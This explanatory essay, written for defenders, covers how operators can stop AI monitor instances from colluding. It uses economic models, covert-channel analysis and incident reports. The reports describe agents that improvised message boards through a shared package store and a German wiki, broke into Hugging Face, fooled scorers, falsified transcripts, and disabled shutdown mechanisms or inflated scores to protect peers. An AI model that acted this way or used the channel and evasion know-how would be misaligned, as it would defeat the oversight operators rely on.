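# Designing incentives and information flow so that AI monitors do not collude

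## What it means for AI monitors to collude

Organisations that run AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) increasingly use other AI systems to check the agents' work. One instance of a model, meaning a running copy with its own instructions and conversation, writes code or answers customers. Another instance reads the result and raises an alarm if something is wrong. Researchers who study collusion between such instances examine when the second one will withhold the alarm, and what the organisation can change beforehand to prevent this.

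Suppose a coding agent submits a change to a hospital's booking system. The change fixes the fault the agent was told to fix, but it also removes the check that keeps one patient from reading another's file. A second instance of the agent reviews every change before it goes live, and it approves this one. No person looks at the code afterwards, because the hospital set up the review to save people that work.

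The second instance is a *monitor*, an AI instance whose job is to review another AI's actions and flag violations. The coding agent is the *overseen agent*, the instance whose actions a monitor reviews. The hospital is the *operator*, the people or organisation that run the agents and set the rules. *Collusion* happens when two or more AI instances act together, against the operator's rules, so that a violation goes unreported.

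A monitor's approval of a flawed change does not by itself prove collusion. The monitor may have missed the flaw, and the chance of such an honest error depends on how hard the flaw is to see, whoever wrote the change. A monitor that is merely weak will therefore probably miss the flaw again when shown the same change with all traces of its author removed. Cooperation is not always collusion either, since a monitor that tells the overseen agent why a change fails and then approves the repaired version is doing its job. The operator's rules determine what counts as collusion, so an operator who never wrote down what a monitor must report will struggle to call its silence a breach.

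*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, classifies collusion as one of three kinds of failure among AI agents. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to work together, conflict when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and collusion when agents cooperate against the designer's wishes. The report also lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures: uneven information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising feedback, weak commitment and trust, goals or abilities that emerge only in the group, and security holes. It counts a lack of trust between agents as a hazard, but in monitoring, an operator would prefer that a monitor and the agent it oversees have no grounds to trust each other with a secret.

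Economists usually define collusion as a secret arrangement between parties who would otherwise compete. Hammond and colleagues drop the condition that the parties would otherwise compete. Two AI systems may have the same goal from the start, so neither has to persuade the other to cooperate, but their cooperation is still unwanted.

### Tirole's model of the bribed supervisor

The standard account of a corrupted inspector comes from economics. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, working paper 1985, published 1986) describes a three-tier hierarchy. The principal at the top wants good work, and the agent at the bottom does the work. The supervisor's only job is to observe something about the agent that the principal cannot, and report it. In the paper's running example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and the principal sees only that the pieces arrive. A production engineer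 inspects a sample and reports how many were bad, but he can forge the evidence to lower that number.

If the principal can see every payment, he can get honest reports by paying the engineer a flat wage, which leaves the engineer no reason to lie, and tying the worker's pay to the engineer's report. This fails if the worker can secretly pay the engineer. The worker loses money for every reported fault and the engineer loses nothing by reporting none, so a small bribe is enough to get the engineer to hide the faults. Tirole concludes that in this extreme case the principal cannot buy the information at any price and would do better not to hire an engineer. The result is weaker if the principal later observes something that depends on the true quality, because he can then base the engineer's pay on it. Operators have such evidence when bad code fails in use, or when they insert a violation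 on purpose and know the right verdict in advance (a *planted case*).

A short inequality, much cruder than Tirole's mathematics, carries the argument over to AI. Let *L* be what the overseen agent loses if the monitor reports it. Let *λ*, between 0 and 1, be the share of any favour that reaches the monitor. *R* is what the monitor gains by reporting instead of keeping silent, counting any penalty for a missed violation, and *G* is the value that the monitor itself places on the violation going through. Silence pays when

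*λL* + *G* > *R*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *L* is 40 and *G* is zero. If favours pass between the instances without loss (*λ* = 1), the operator must offer at least 40 for a report, but above 40 the pair can profit by staging a violation, reporting it and sharing the reward. If the operator restricts the ways of returning a favour enough to lower *λ* to 0.25, any reward between 10 and 40 is enough to get an honest report without making staged violations profitable. Isolating the instances therefore lets the operator offer smaller rewards with less risk of staged violations. A large *G* removes this benefit. With *λ* still at 0.25 and *G* at 35, the monitor keeps silent until the reward passes 45, which is high enough to make staged violations profitable again. In Tirole's original model, *G* is always zero because the supervisor cares only about his income.

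AI instances earn no wages, but Tirole thought that even among people most hidden transfers would take forms other than cash. Between AI instances, the nearest equivalent is a returned favour, where the monitor approves the agent's work and the agent later approves the monitor's work when it is the reviewer. An operator can prevent this exchange by never letting the overseen agent review its monitor. A shared goal can replace the favour, since a monitor that wants the harmful change to go live will approve it without getting anything in return. Collusion can also occur without a favour or a shared goal. The sociologist Crozier, whom Tirole cites, found that foremen in a French accounting office and in the state tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their employees, which made it very hard to learn from them what went on in their shops.

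A monitor can collude by not looking for problems as well as by hiding the ones it finds. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends the model to a supervisor who takes a side payment and stops looking. A log of the files an AI monitor opened can expose a monitor that never looked, but it makes one that read everything and approved the change despite finding a problem look diligent.

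### What collusion needs

Collusion between self-interested parties is fragile because each may gain by breaking the agreement. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) draw on the economics of cartels to identify what sustains one: a small group that deals repeatedly, members who can observe one another and detect cheating, and a credible punishment for cheating. Monitors would similarly need a way to agree, a way to check whether the others kept the agreement, and a reason not to break it. An operator can try to prevent collusion by undermining each of these conditions.

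| Collusion needs | Between AI instances, this can come from | The operator can |
|---|---|---|
| A way to agree | Messages, shared files, a side channel, or reasoning so alike that no message is necessary | Isolate instances, assign monitors at random, mix different models |
| A way to see whether the other kept to it | Sight of each other's verdicts, shared context, persistent memory | Narrow what each instance sees and remembers |
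| A reason not to break ranks | Favours still to come, fear of retaliation, a shared goal | Reward reports, grant leniency to the first to confess, end repeated dealings |

A *side channel* is a path that instances can use to pass information, even though nobody built it for that. *Shared context* is text, files or history that more than one instance can read while working. *Persistent memory* is anything an instance can store in one session and read in a later one.

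Auctions show why the second row deserves as much attention as the first. As Idowu and colleagues recount, the economist Klemperer argued that open ascending auctions suit cartels because bidders can signal to one another and immediately punish a defector. Under sealed bids, a member can undercut the cartel and win before the others notice. Even if the members talked freely beforehand, they can't check one another's bids during the auction.

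Much of the research on collusion between language models is about hidden messages. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment in which Motwani and colleagues asked one model to hide a message in innocent-looking text while another model watched. GPT-4 got the message through undetected 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 18% of the time, while the older GPT-2 showed no ability to do it. One partial remedy is to paraphrase everything the models send each other, which keeps the meaning but destroys any code that depends on the exact choice of words. Paraphrasing does not stop a monitor from colluding by keeping silent about a problem, because its approval contains no hidden message to destroy.

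### From the lenient monitor to the capable adversary

Some colluders don't need everything the table lists. Two instances that want the same outcome aren't tempted to betray each other, so they don't need to check on or punish each other. Whether a measure works therefore depends on why the monitor keeps quiet. Adversaries fall into four grades according to that reason, from the mildest up.

A *lenient monitor* goes easy on its peers without planning to. This is not strictly collusion, because the monitor has agreed to nothing, but the operator still doesn't learn of the problems. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied the nearest case, a model that reviews its own work. They planted comments in software projects that steered models into writing insecure code, kept the patches where this worked, and asked the same model whether to approve them. In one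 setting, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch when the question followed its own earlier turn as when the same patch appeared in a fresh conversation. On a separate coding task, the models' scores ranked a working patch above a broken one 99% of the time in a fresh conversation, but 89% of the time when a model wrote and scored the patch in the same reply.

Merely telling a model that it had written the patch hardly changed its scores, and giving it more room to reason did not reliably help. Moving the work into a fresh conversation did help, so an operator who knows about this leniency can easily avoid it. The evidence is limited because the tasks were short, none of the ten models was newer than August 2025, and a model that is lenient with its own work may or may not be lenient with a peer's. Despite these limits, the evidence supports Khullar and colleagues' conclusion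 that ruling out scheming does not rule out failures that look like collusion, and that such failures are weak evidence of scheming.

A *reward-driven colluder* colludes only when the rewards and penalties it faces favour collusion, so its *G* in the inequality is zero. Pricing software comes close to the pure type. Assad and colleagues, as summarised by Hammond and colleagues, studied German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms and found margins 28% higher in markets with two competitors. Such programs are also easy to deter, because they respond to little besides rewards and penalties. In simulations by Chica and colleagues, which Idowu and colleagues reproduce, learning algorithms had settled on high prices, but their collusion nearly disappeared once the penalty for pricing above the market average was large enough. Those simulated sellers could only set prices, and the penalty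 needed no informant, so the result is weak evidence of how a language model would weigh a reward for reporting a peer.

A *goal-driven colluder* wants an outcome outside the reward scheme and gives up reward to get it. The closest evidence comes from *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), in which Potter and colleagues told eight models about their past dealings with another AI and gave them tasks that could lead to its shutdown. All eight protected the peer at least some of the time without being asked to. They put errors into their answers, disabled shutdown mechanisms or feigned compliance, at rates that reached 99% in some conditions. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* lists score inflation among the methods, and a colluding monitor would also submit inflated scores.

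Researchers disagree about how much the peer-preservation experiments prove. Google DeepMind researchers had found that models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves once the prompts no longer stressed the importance of completing the assigned goal. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Song, one of the researchers behind the peer-preservation experiments, replied that her team's prompts contained no such language. The models' motive is also in doubt. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication on the forum LessWrong, replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, protection was no stronger for the AI than for the human. This suggests a general reluctance to harm anyone the model has dealt with, rather than solidarity among AIs. That would be better for an operator, because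 a monitor that doesn't know who produced the work would have no one to protect. Setting aside an assigned task is also a smaller sacrifice than giving up a reward, so the models' behavior may not meet the full definition of collusion.

The *capable adversary* is a goal-driven colluder that plans over many steps, finds channels nobody intended and recognises tests. Experiments have found some of these traits separately. The hidden-message experiment found more skill in stronger models, and its best performer, GPT-4, dates from 2023. Some of the models in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* complied only when they expected someone to be watching. None of these experiments shows one system combining all the traits against an operator's defences. But a measure that works only if the monitor doesn't notice the test will fail first against this adversary, and a measure that relies on reward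 may have no effect on it.

### Borrowing from the fight against cartels

Human institutions have fought cartels and rigged bids for a long time, and Idowu and colleagues sort their methods into five categories, each with a counterpart for AI agents:

- Sanctions become deductions from an agent's reward, the loss of tools or memory, and exclusion from the system.
- Leniency and whistleblowing become immunity or a bounty for the agent that reports.
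- Monitoring and auditing become logs of messages, actions and memory use, with some audits at random so that agents cannot predict them.
- Market design, the rules about who meets whom and who sees what, becomes restricted message formats, partial views of the system and a mixed population of models.
- Governance becomes rotation of overseers, staged deployment, human power to shut the system down, and a separation between the team that tunes the agents and the team that sets the detection thresholds.

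The mapping comes with obstacles that human enforcers face in milder form or not at all. One is attribution. Investigators can trace a cartel to a meeting and a person, but a monitor's silence may stem from the monitor, the agent it oversees or training they shared. Another is identity fluidity. Anyone who controls an agent can easily copy, reset or slightly alter it, and penalizing a version that no longer runs deters nothing. This problem is worst in open markets, where a developer can redeploy an agent to shed its bad record. A single operator who controls every copy can at least keep an accurate register of them.

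The boundary problem is that harmful collusion is hard to distinguish from good cooperation. It is also hard to distinguish from mere resemblance, since two honest monitors with the same training may return the same verdicts. The last obstacle is adaptation, because agents that learn which patterns are penalized may avoid them and continue colluding.

Idowu and colleagues propose these measures in a conceptual analysis and leave the testing to others. Their typical colluder is a trading or pricing agent, and they describe the overseer as having no stake in the agents' reward. Having no stake protects only against reward-driven collusion, because a lenient or goal-driven monitor keeps silent even without one. They mention only briefly, under governance, that agents may corrupt an AI overseer. Their more practical warning is that the measures can conflict, since restrictions on communication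 can weaken a leniency programme if they also stop agents from reporting. An operator who separates instances from one another therefore has to leave each of them a way to reach the operator.

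## Isolating monitor instances from one another

To separate AI instances, the operator lists every resource that two instances can both access, removes whatever the task doesn't need, makes the remaining resources one-way, and logs what still passes through them. Listing the resources requires the most care, because it is easy to overlook one that looks like routine infrastructure.

### The channel inventory

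A resource becomes a channel between two instances when one can change it and the other can notice the change. To find these channels, the operator lists which instances can write to each resource and which can read it. This is quicker than checking every pair of instances, since 20 instances already make 380 ordered pairs. Channels through shared services are harder to spot. A service connects two instances if one's request leaves a trace that the other can see, even though neither can open the other's files.

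For the hospital whose AI monitor reviews changes to a booking system, the inventory might look like this:

| Resource | What the monitor needs from it | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Network and internet | Usually nothing | Disconnect the monitor |
| Package store, the service that supplies software to programs | Software for the review | Install it beforehand, then cut the connection |
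| File system | The changed files and the code around them | Hand over a frozen copy and delete it afterwards |
| Task queue | One item at a time | Hand out items singly and hide the queue |
| Logs | Nothing | Record from outside, and let no instance read the record |
| Accounts and passwords | At most its own | Issue separate ones that expire with the review |
| The reviewed work | All of it | Standardise the layout and remove remarks addressed to the reviewer |
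| The verdict | A way to deliver it | Send it to the operator in a fixed form |

Taking a tool away is safer than restricting it. A coding agent has to run programs, but a monitor can do much of its work by reading text and returning a verdict. A monitor that can't run programs has no obvious way to write to a shared file. It also can't test the code it reviews, but the hospital can make up for most of that loss by having an ordinary script run the tests and add the results to what the monitor reads.

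The monitor must receive the work it reviews from the overseen agent, and somebody must receive the monitor's verdict. If both paths are one-way, the monitor never writes to the agent directly. It reports to the operator's software, which tells the agent whether to repair the change. The operator's own equipment should enforce the direction, because a "read only" permission may still let a reader leave traces that others can see. A frozen copy of the work avoids this problem because it has no live connection to the original.

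### Lampson's confinement problem

An operator who works through the whole inventory will still leave some channels open. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) explains why. It considers a customer who runs another person's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. The customer can block files and messages, but the program must still produce certain outputs, such as a bill for its use, and the figures on the bill can carry other information. The program can also vary how hard it works to slow down another program on the same machine, which can read the slowdowns as a signal. Lampson called side channels of this last kind covert channels.

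An operator can't remove a monitor's verdict without ending the review, so the verdict remains a possible channel, like the bill in Lampson's confinement problem. Covert channels are harder to list. Monitors that have no files in common may share a processor, and even monitors on separate machines may affect how quickly a shared queue moves. Any effect that another instance can observe can carry information, so no operator can be sure of having listed every channel.

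Under Lampson's rules for confinement, a confined program may call another program only if that program is trusted or is itself confined. A monitor is therefore not confined if it relies on a shared service that is neither trusted nor confined. Lampson also noted that hiding every covert effect could take a lot of resources, and that a customer who can accept some leakage could use fewer by limiting how much information the remaining channels can carry.

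### How much a verdict can carry

A monitor that can return *N* different outputs can convey at most log₂ *N* bits per review, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. So *n* reviews can convey at most *n* log₂ *N* bits.

| Output the monitor may return | Possible values | Most bits per review | Most bits in 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Yes, no or "cannot judge" | 3 | about 1.6 | about 1,600 |
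| Approval, or one of 16 listed faults | 17 | about 4.1 | about 4,100 |
| A score from 0 to 100 | 101 | about 6.7 | about 6,700 |

At eight bits per character, 1,000 bits can encode a message of 125 characters, and 6,700 bits can encode one of roughly 830. A written explanation can carry far more information. If its author chooses 100 times between two equally natural wordings, those choices alone can carry 100 bits, or 100,000 bits over 1,000 reviews.

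A monitor can reach these ceilings only by giving up honest reviewing. Suppose honest monitors flag 5% of changes. A monitor that used its yes-or-no verdicts to send a message at full capacity would flag about half, and the operator would notice. If it keeps its flag rate at *p* = 0.05 to avoid suspicion, the ceiling falls to −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), or about 0.29 bits per review, which is 290 bits in 1,000 reviews. Planted cases lower the ceiling further because they expose a monitor that gives the wrong verdict.

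The calculation covers only the content of the verdict. Timing can also carry information, so the operator should release verdicts in batches at fixed times. Even a low ceiling may allow collusion, because two instances that already share eight plans need only three bits to choose one. Narrow outputs make it harder for instances to pass on a password or work out a detailed plan, but they can't make a monitor report misbehavior.

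Limiting monitors to yes-or-no verdicts makes human review harder. Suppose a reviewer has time to check 20 of 1,000 changes. With scores, she can check the 20 highest-scoring changes. If a yes-or-no monitor flags 60 changes instead, she can't rank them, and a random 20 will contain on average a third of the real violations among the 60. She also gets no explanation, so she has to find each fault herself.

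Splitting the output avoids most of this drawback. The score and explanation go to a store that only people can open, while the overseen agent receives a yes or no, or at most a fault from the list. The tight limit on information then applies to everything another instance can see. This depends on people reading the explanations themselves, though. Someone with 1,000 of them to read will be tempted to have an AI summarise them, which reopens the wide channel.

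### The Hugging Face message board

Isolation failed on a large scale in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research examine the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

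Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer, but all the agents drew their software from one package store. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the store's makers had not designed it to keep users apart, and agents could notice one another's downloads before any agent had sent a message. The separation between the store's users therefore failed first. The block on internet access failed later, through previously unknown flaws in the store.

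OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the first message to May 12, when an agent in a training run asked whether any other agent had a file it was missing. In early July, the company rebuilt the package store after an outage, which happened to erase the message board. Agents had set up another by July 8. Wijk and colleagues also found agents exchanging files elsewhere, although the main board carried most of the traffic. OpenAI has since removed the package store from that research environment.

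These agents were taking a cybersecurity test and trying to fool its automated scorer, so they were in the position of the overseen agent, not the monitor. The case therefore shows how agents under review can get around isolation, but not whether a monitor would try. A monitor might feel less pressure to do so. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898, that its models had never solved. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely as any other to be discussed. A monitor rarely faces an impossible task if it may answer "cannot judge", which is a good reason to allow that answer even though it takes an extra 0.6 bits.

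The messages also changed what agents were willing to do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that paused because an action went beyond its instructions, then carried on when another agent posted a "go". Others read the board and refused to take part. If an agent can send messages to its monitor, it might similarly persuade the monitor not to file a report, so the messages a monitor can receive need as much attention as those it can send.

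The investigation comes closer to monitoring than the attack does. The investigators couldn't read so many long transcripts themselves, so they had instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model, do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues report that their AI reviewers often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators caught no reviewer lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. Reading the records of finished runs was enough to make reviewers sympathetic to the agents, even without a message board.

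### The German wiki

In September 2026 the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Its main finding, according to Clark in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 472*, was 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had a test that required them to look things up on the web, and they used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions. Fortune (2026) reports that this went on for roughly two months.

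OpenAI had allowed these agents to read the web but not write to it. This rule works only if every website keeps reading and writing separate, and OpenAI did not control the websites. The agents probably used other sites besides the wiki. Slade Byrd, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that the agents had tried a variety of venues, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding more. OpenAI has acknowledged the wiki case, but the evidence for the other sites comes from the volunteers.

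These agents weren't monitors either, but workers helping one another cheat. The inventory of monitors' resources should still reflect what they showed, which is that an operator can't make a resource someone else runs read-only just by telling agents not to write to it. A monitor that has to check a fact can work from saved web pages on an offline machine.

Models from more than one company have done this. Anderson recounts in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the UK's AI Security Institute saw instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 use public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. Those instances were also taking tests, so none of the three cases is direct evidence of monitors building communication channels.

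### Sealed or monitored channels

The incidents have divided opinion on whether sealing is the right response. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers that Clark quotes, recommends giving groups of agents "explicit, transparent, and auditable communication primitives", or built-in ways to communicate that people and other agents can inspect. Clark argues from the incidents that agents without a channel tend to improvise one, so the operator may as well supply one and watch it.

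Anderson worries that if operators keep breaking up groups of agents that communicate, the groups that survive will be the more persistent and better hidden ones. He cites the message board that came back after OpenAI erased it, though he grants that the incident is mixed evidence for his wider claim that such groups drift towards ambitious goals. A visible channel also helps investigators, who learned much of what they know about the July attack by reading the board.

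However, OpenAI thinks the improvised channels arose partly because it had trained its models with an official one. Agents that had learned to work together through a collaboration tool sought out other agents when the tool was switched off. If that is right, an official channel may teach agents to seek the contact it was meant to provide. It can also spread violations. In DeepMind's own experiment, a way of cheating spread through an official shared library. Somebody also has to read what the agents write. Agents posted 70,000 messages and files to the July board in about five days. The investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits to analyse the records and still had to rely on AI reviewers they didn't fully trust.

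Monitors have much less need to communicate with each other than worker agents do. Workers communicate to divide up a job and avoid duplicating work. A monitor reviewing one change needs only the change, the rules and a way to contact the operator, so isolating it from other monitors does little to hinder its review.

Isolating monitors makes it harder to catch a violation spread over several pieces of work. Anderson describes a hacking group that split a spying campaign into harmless-looking subtasks for separate instances of Anthropic's Claude, which defeated monitoring of the separate parts. Isolated monitors could each approve one piece of such a scheme. Letting them communicate would fix this, but it would also give them a channel they could use to collude. The operator can instead give all the pieces to one further monitor that sees none of the earlier verdicts.

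It is therefore better to block every path between monitor instances and give each instance one recorded path to the operator. Operators who accept DeepMind's argument can still apply it to their workers. A recorded path also makes violations easier to recognise, since a monitor with a proper way to ask for help has no innocent reason to leave notes for a peer. It is not known whether isolated monitors would still improvise channels. They have less need to than the agents in the incidents did, but nobody has shown that need is the only cause.

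### Signs that isolation has failed

Several kinds of evidence should make an operator suspect a hidden channel:

- An instance writes to a place that its task gives it no reason to touch. OpenAI's agents left their first file in the package store on April 20, 11 weeks before the July board.
- Its verdict or written reasoning mentions other instances, or facts that were not in its input. The operator can test for this by putting a unique, harmless phrase into one monitor's input and searching the output of all the others.
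- It touches a decoy, a file or service that no task requires. OpenAI is adding tripwires of this kind.
- A shared service carries traffic that nobody can explain.
- Two monitors make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. This sign is ambiguous, because shared training can have the same effect.

Warning signs help only if someone acts on them. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board. On June 27, staff traced an alert to the board, and the person on call advised that the test could continue. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken control of the store, but the response leaders did not understand the board's significance. Containment began on July 20, about eight weeks after the first sighting. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff must pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is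 false. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI improved its monitoring already knowing about the incident.

The records may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, in what looked like small tests. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors receive. These statements are hard to reconcile unless they concern different records. Either way, an operator should have the log written by equipment that no instance can reach. The operator should also repeat the inventory, because a series of seemingly harmless changes to a system can open a path that was closed at the last check.

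### How isolation fares against each adversary

Isolation does very little about a *lenient monitor*, because its leniency comes from its own reading of the work and not from messages it receives. This may have been the case with the AI reviewers in the July investigation.

Isolation should work well against a *reward-driven colluder*, because an isolated monitor can neither arrange a favour nor check that it will receive one. In the inequality *λL* + *G* > *R*, isolation pushes *λ* towards zero, so even a small reward is enough to make the monitor report. This conclusion is theoretical, because no monitor in either incident had to choose between a reward and a favour.

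A *goal-driven colluder* loses its peers' help but keeps its motive. That help can matter a great deal. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents on the July board reached milestones that similar agents working alone probably could not have. Some of those agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group, though in many cases the recruiters who persuaded them had picked agents with little budget left for their tasks. Sealing the channels prevents this kind of teamwork, but the monitor can still approve a harmful change alone.

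An operator should not expect isolation to hold against a capable adversary. The July agents worked on shared plans for days, found unintended channels and exploited previously unknown flaws. They had tools that a monitor doesn't need and ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products, so a monitor that only reads text and returns a narrow verdict would be much harder to reach. But a capable adversary would also try to deceive human reviewers, and OpenAI found little evidence that the July agents did. Against such an adversary, isolation can slow the flow of information and raise the chance of an alarm if it uses several independent barriers. Even with every channel closed, it can't prevent instances that reason alike from making the same choice.

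## Limiting shared context and persistent memory

Isolation stops two instances from exchanging messages while they work, but they can still collude over time if each can find out what the other did before. A monitor may keep quiet to return an earlier favour or to avoid later retaliation. Both motives depend on the two instances meeting again and being able to tell that they have met before. An operator can weaken these motives by controlling what instances store and what they can read about one another.

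### Why collusion needs a memory

Suppose that two long-running agents review each other's work and both have violations to hide. Economists treat an agreement to keep silent as a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice each round. Each agent gains 1 in every round in which both keep silent. An agent that reports the other gains 4 at once and nothing afterwards, because the other never covers for it again.

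The choice depends on the *discount factor* *d*, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of a gain of 1 in the next round. It reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. Permanent silence is worth

1 + *d* + *d*² + … = 1/(1 − *d*).

Monitors stay silent if this value is at least 4, which requires *d* to be at least 0.75. At *d* = 0.95, the value is 20, five times the gain from reporting.

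Suppose recognition survives to the next round only with probability *q*, and the bargain ends when recognition is lost. A later round then counts only if recognition has lasted that long, so the effective discount factor is *d* times *q*. At *d* = 0.95, the monitors can no longer sustain silence once *q* drops below about 0.79.

| Chance that recognition survives (*q*) | Effective factor | Value of silence | Does silence hold against a gain of 4? |
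|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.95 | 20.0 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 6.9 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 4.2 | Barely |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 3.0 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 1.9 | No |

A larger reward for reporting would raise the threshold for *q*. But the calculation assumes that agents stop covering for each other when they no longer recognise each other, and they may instead cover for any stranger. An agent that reports a peer then loses its peers' silence only if they recognise it, and otherwise carries on as before. If recognition leads to permanent punishment, silence holds as long as

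1/(1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + *d*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *d*).

At *d* = 0.95, this is true for any *q* above about 0.16. Hiding identities is therefore much less effective against a model that covers for strangers by default. The operator can check for this default by giving monitors planted cases from agents they have never dealt with.

### Cooperation among strangers

Even perfect anonymity doesn't rule out collusion. Kandori (1992) showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* that a community can sustain cooperation even when each member knows only its own experience. Pei (2023) sets out the model in *Lecture 16*. In every round, players are paired at random, and each chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Players see what their partner did but never learn who the partner was or what happened in other pairs. In a group of colluding monitors, cooperating would mean keeping silent and defecting would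 mean reporting.

Kandori's players follow a contagion strategy. Everyone starts by keeping silent, but once either player in a pair reports, both report in every later round, whoever their partners are. Starting from one informer, the number of players who will keep reporting can double each round, so it can reach all 32 members of a group in five rounds. The informer therefore ends up among players who report it, even though none of them knows who started it. If players care enough about later rounds, the prospect of being reported outweighs the gain from the first report.

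The threat is not always credible. A player who has just seen the first report may prefer to keep silent and slow the spread of reporting, since most of the group is still cooperating. Kandori's players carry out the threat only if they lose a lot by keeping silent while their partner reports, and Pei notes that this loss has to become implausibly large as the group grows. A single report also ends cooperation permanently.

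Ellison dealt with both problems in 1994 by softening the punishment. After each round, a random draw that everyone can see determines whether the punishment continues or ends for everyone. Players then gain less from slowing the spread, so they carry out the threat, and cooperation can recover from an occasional slip. His result holds for any size of gain and loss if players are patient enough. He also showed that very patient players can sustain cooperation without the public draw.

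Whether AI monitors meet the conditions depends on how the operator sets them up:

| What the theory needs | Long-running agents that review one another | A fresh monitor for every review |
|---|---|---|
| Players see what their partner did | Yes, if they see the verdicts on their work | No, if verdicts go only to the operator |
| Players remember whether they have seen a report | Yes | No |
| Players value later rounds highly | Possibly | Only if an instance cares about its successors |
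| Everyone follows the same strategy | Possibly, through common training | Possibly, through common training |
| Both sides can cheat | Yes | No, if agents never review their monitors |

The second row matters most to an operator. Kandori's players don't need to recognise anyone, but each must remember whether it has ever seen a report. A reset erases that memory, which pseudonyms leave intact. Even incomplete resets help. Suppose each instance keeps its memory from one round to the next with probability *s* and otherwise starts again as a trusting player. A distrustful instance can make at most one partner distrustful per round, so the number of distrustful instances is multiplied on average by at most 2*s* each round. If *s* is below one half, distrust dies out, and an informer has much less to fear.

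The last row offers less protection than it seems. A bargain between an overseen agent and its monitor resembles a sale, in which the agent, as buyer, decides whether to trust the monitor with a favour and the monitor, as seller, decides whether to repay it. Contagion can't sustain such a bargain, because a cheated buyer gains nothing by refusing the next seller, who is probably still honest. But *Enforcing social norms* (Deb and Gonzalez-Diaz, 2019) showed that an initial phase of trust-building can restore cooperation. The construction works for patient players in a large community, but they must track how far the game has progressed, which a fresh instance can't do unless it is given that information.

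Small teams need none of these mechanisms to collude. Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain in *Sustaining Cooperation* that members of a small group who can accurately observe one another can punish or exclude anyone who doesn't cooperate. Five long-running reviewers who know one another's records can do the same, so the operator should worry about them before worrying about contagion in a large pool.

An operator can also exploit a weakness in Ellison's scheme. Pei points out that the scheme copes better with occasional random slips than with players who always defect. A player who believes there are many constant defectors may see no reason to resume cooperation after an amnesty. Monitors that always report are defectors of this kind, so the operator could run ordinary scripts that check for known faults and tell the other monitors that the scripts are there.

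### Starting each review with a fresh instance

The simplest way to remove memory is to start a new monitor instance for every review and shut it down after it gives its verdict. Each instance starts with the rules and the work it will review, and nothing it learns carries over to the next review.

Persistent memory can preserve malicious content, as it did in simulations by the company Emergence AI. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, calls the study Emergence World 2. According to Inc. Russia, it consisted of eight virtual towns with ten agents each. Seven towns ran on a single model and the eighth on a mixture, and most lasted 16 days. Between the fourth and seventh days, the researchers sent the agents messages linking to a malicious page. In all seven towns still running at the time, agents recognised the danger and warned the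 others. Some of them interacted with the malicious content anyway, and in several cases agents saved it to long-term memory as useful technical information. One agent tried the link again about 46 hours after the attack ended.

Techno-Science concludes that a check straight after the attack could have suggested that the problem was over. An operator who breaks up a collusive arrangement faces the same risk if the agents have saved its terms. However, the agents in the simulations weren't monitors, and Emergence AI ran each town only once. Angelo writes that agents can "easily" team up to get round restrictions (*AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, 2026), but single runs can show only that they sometimes do.

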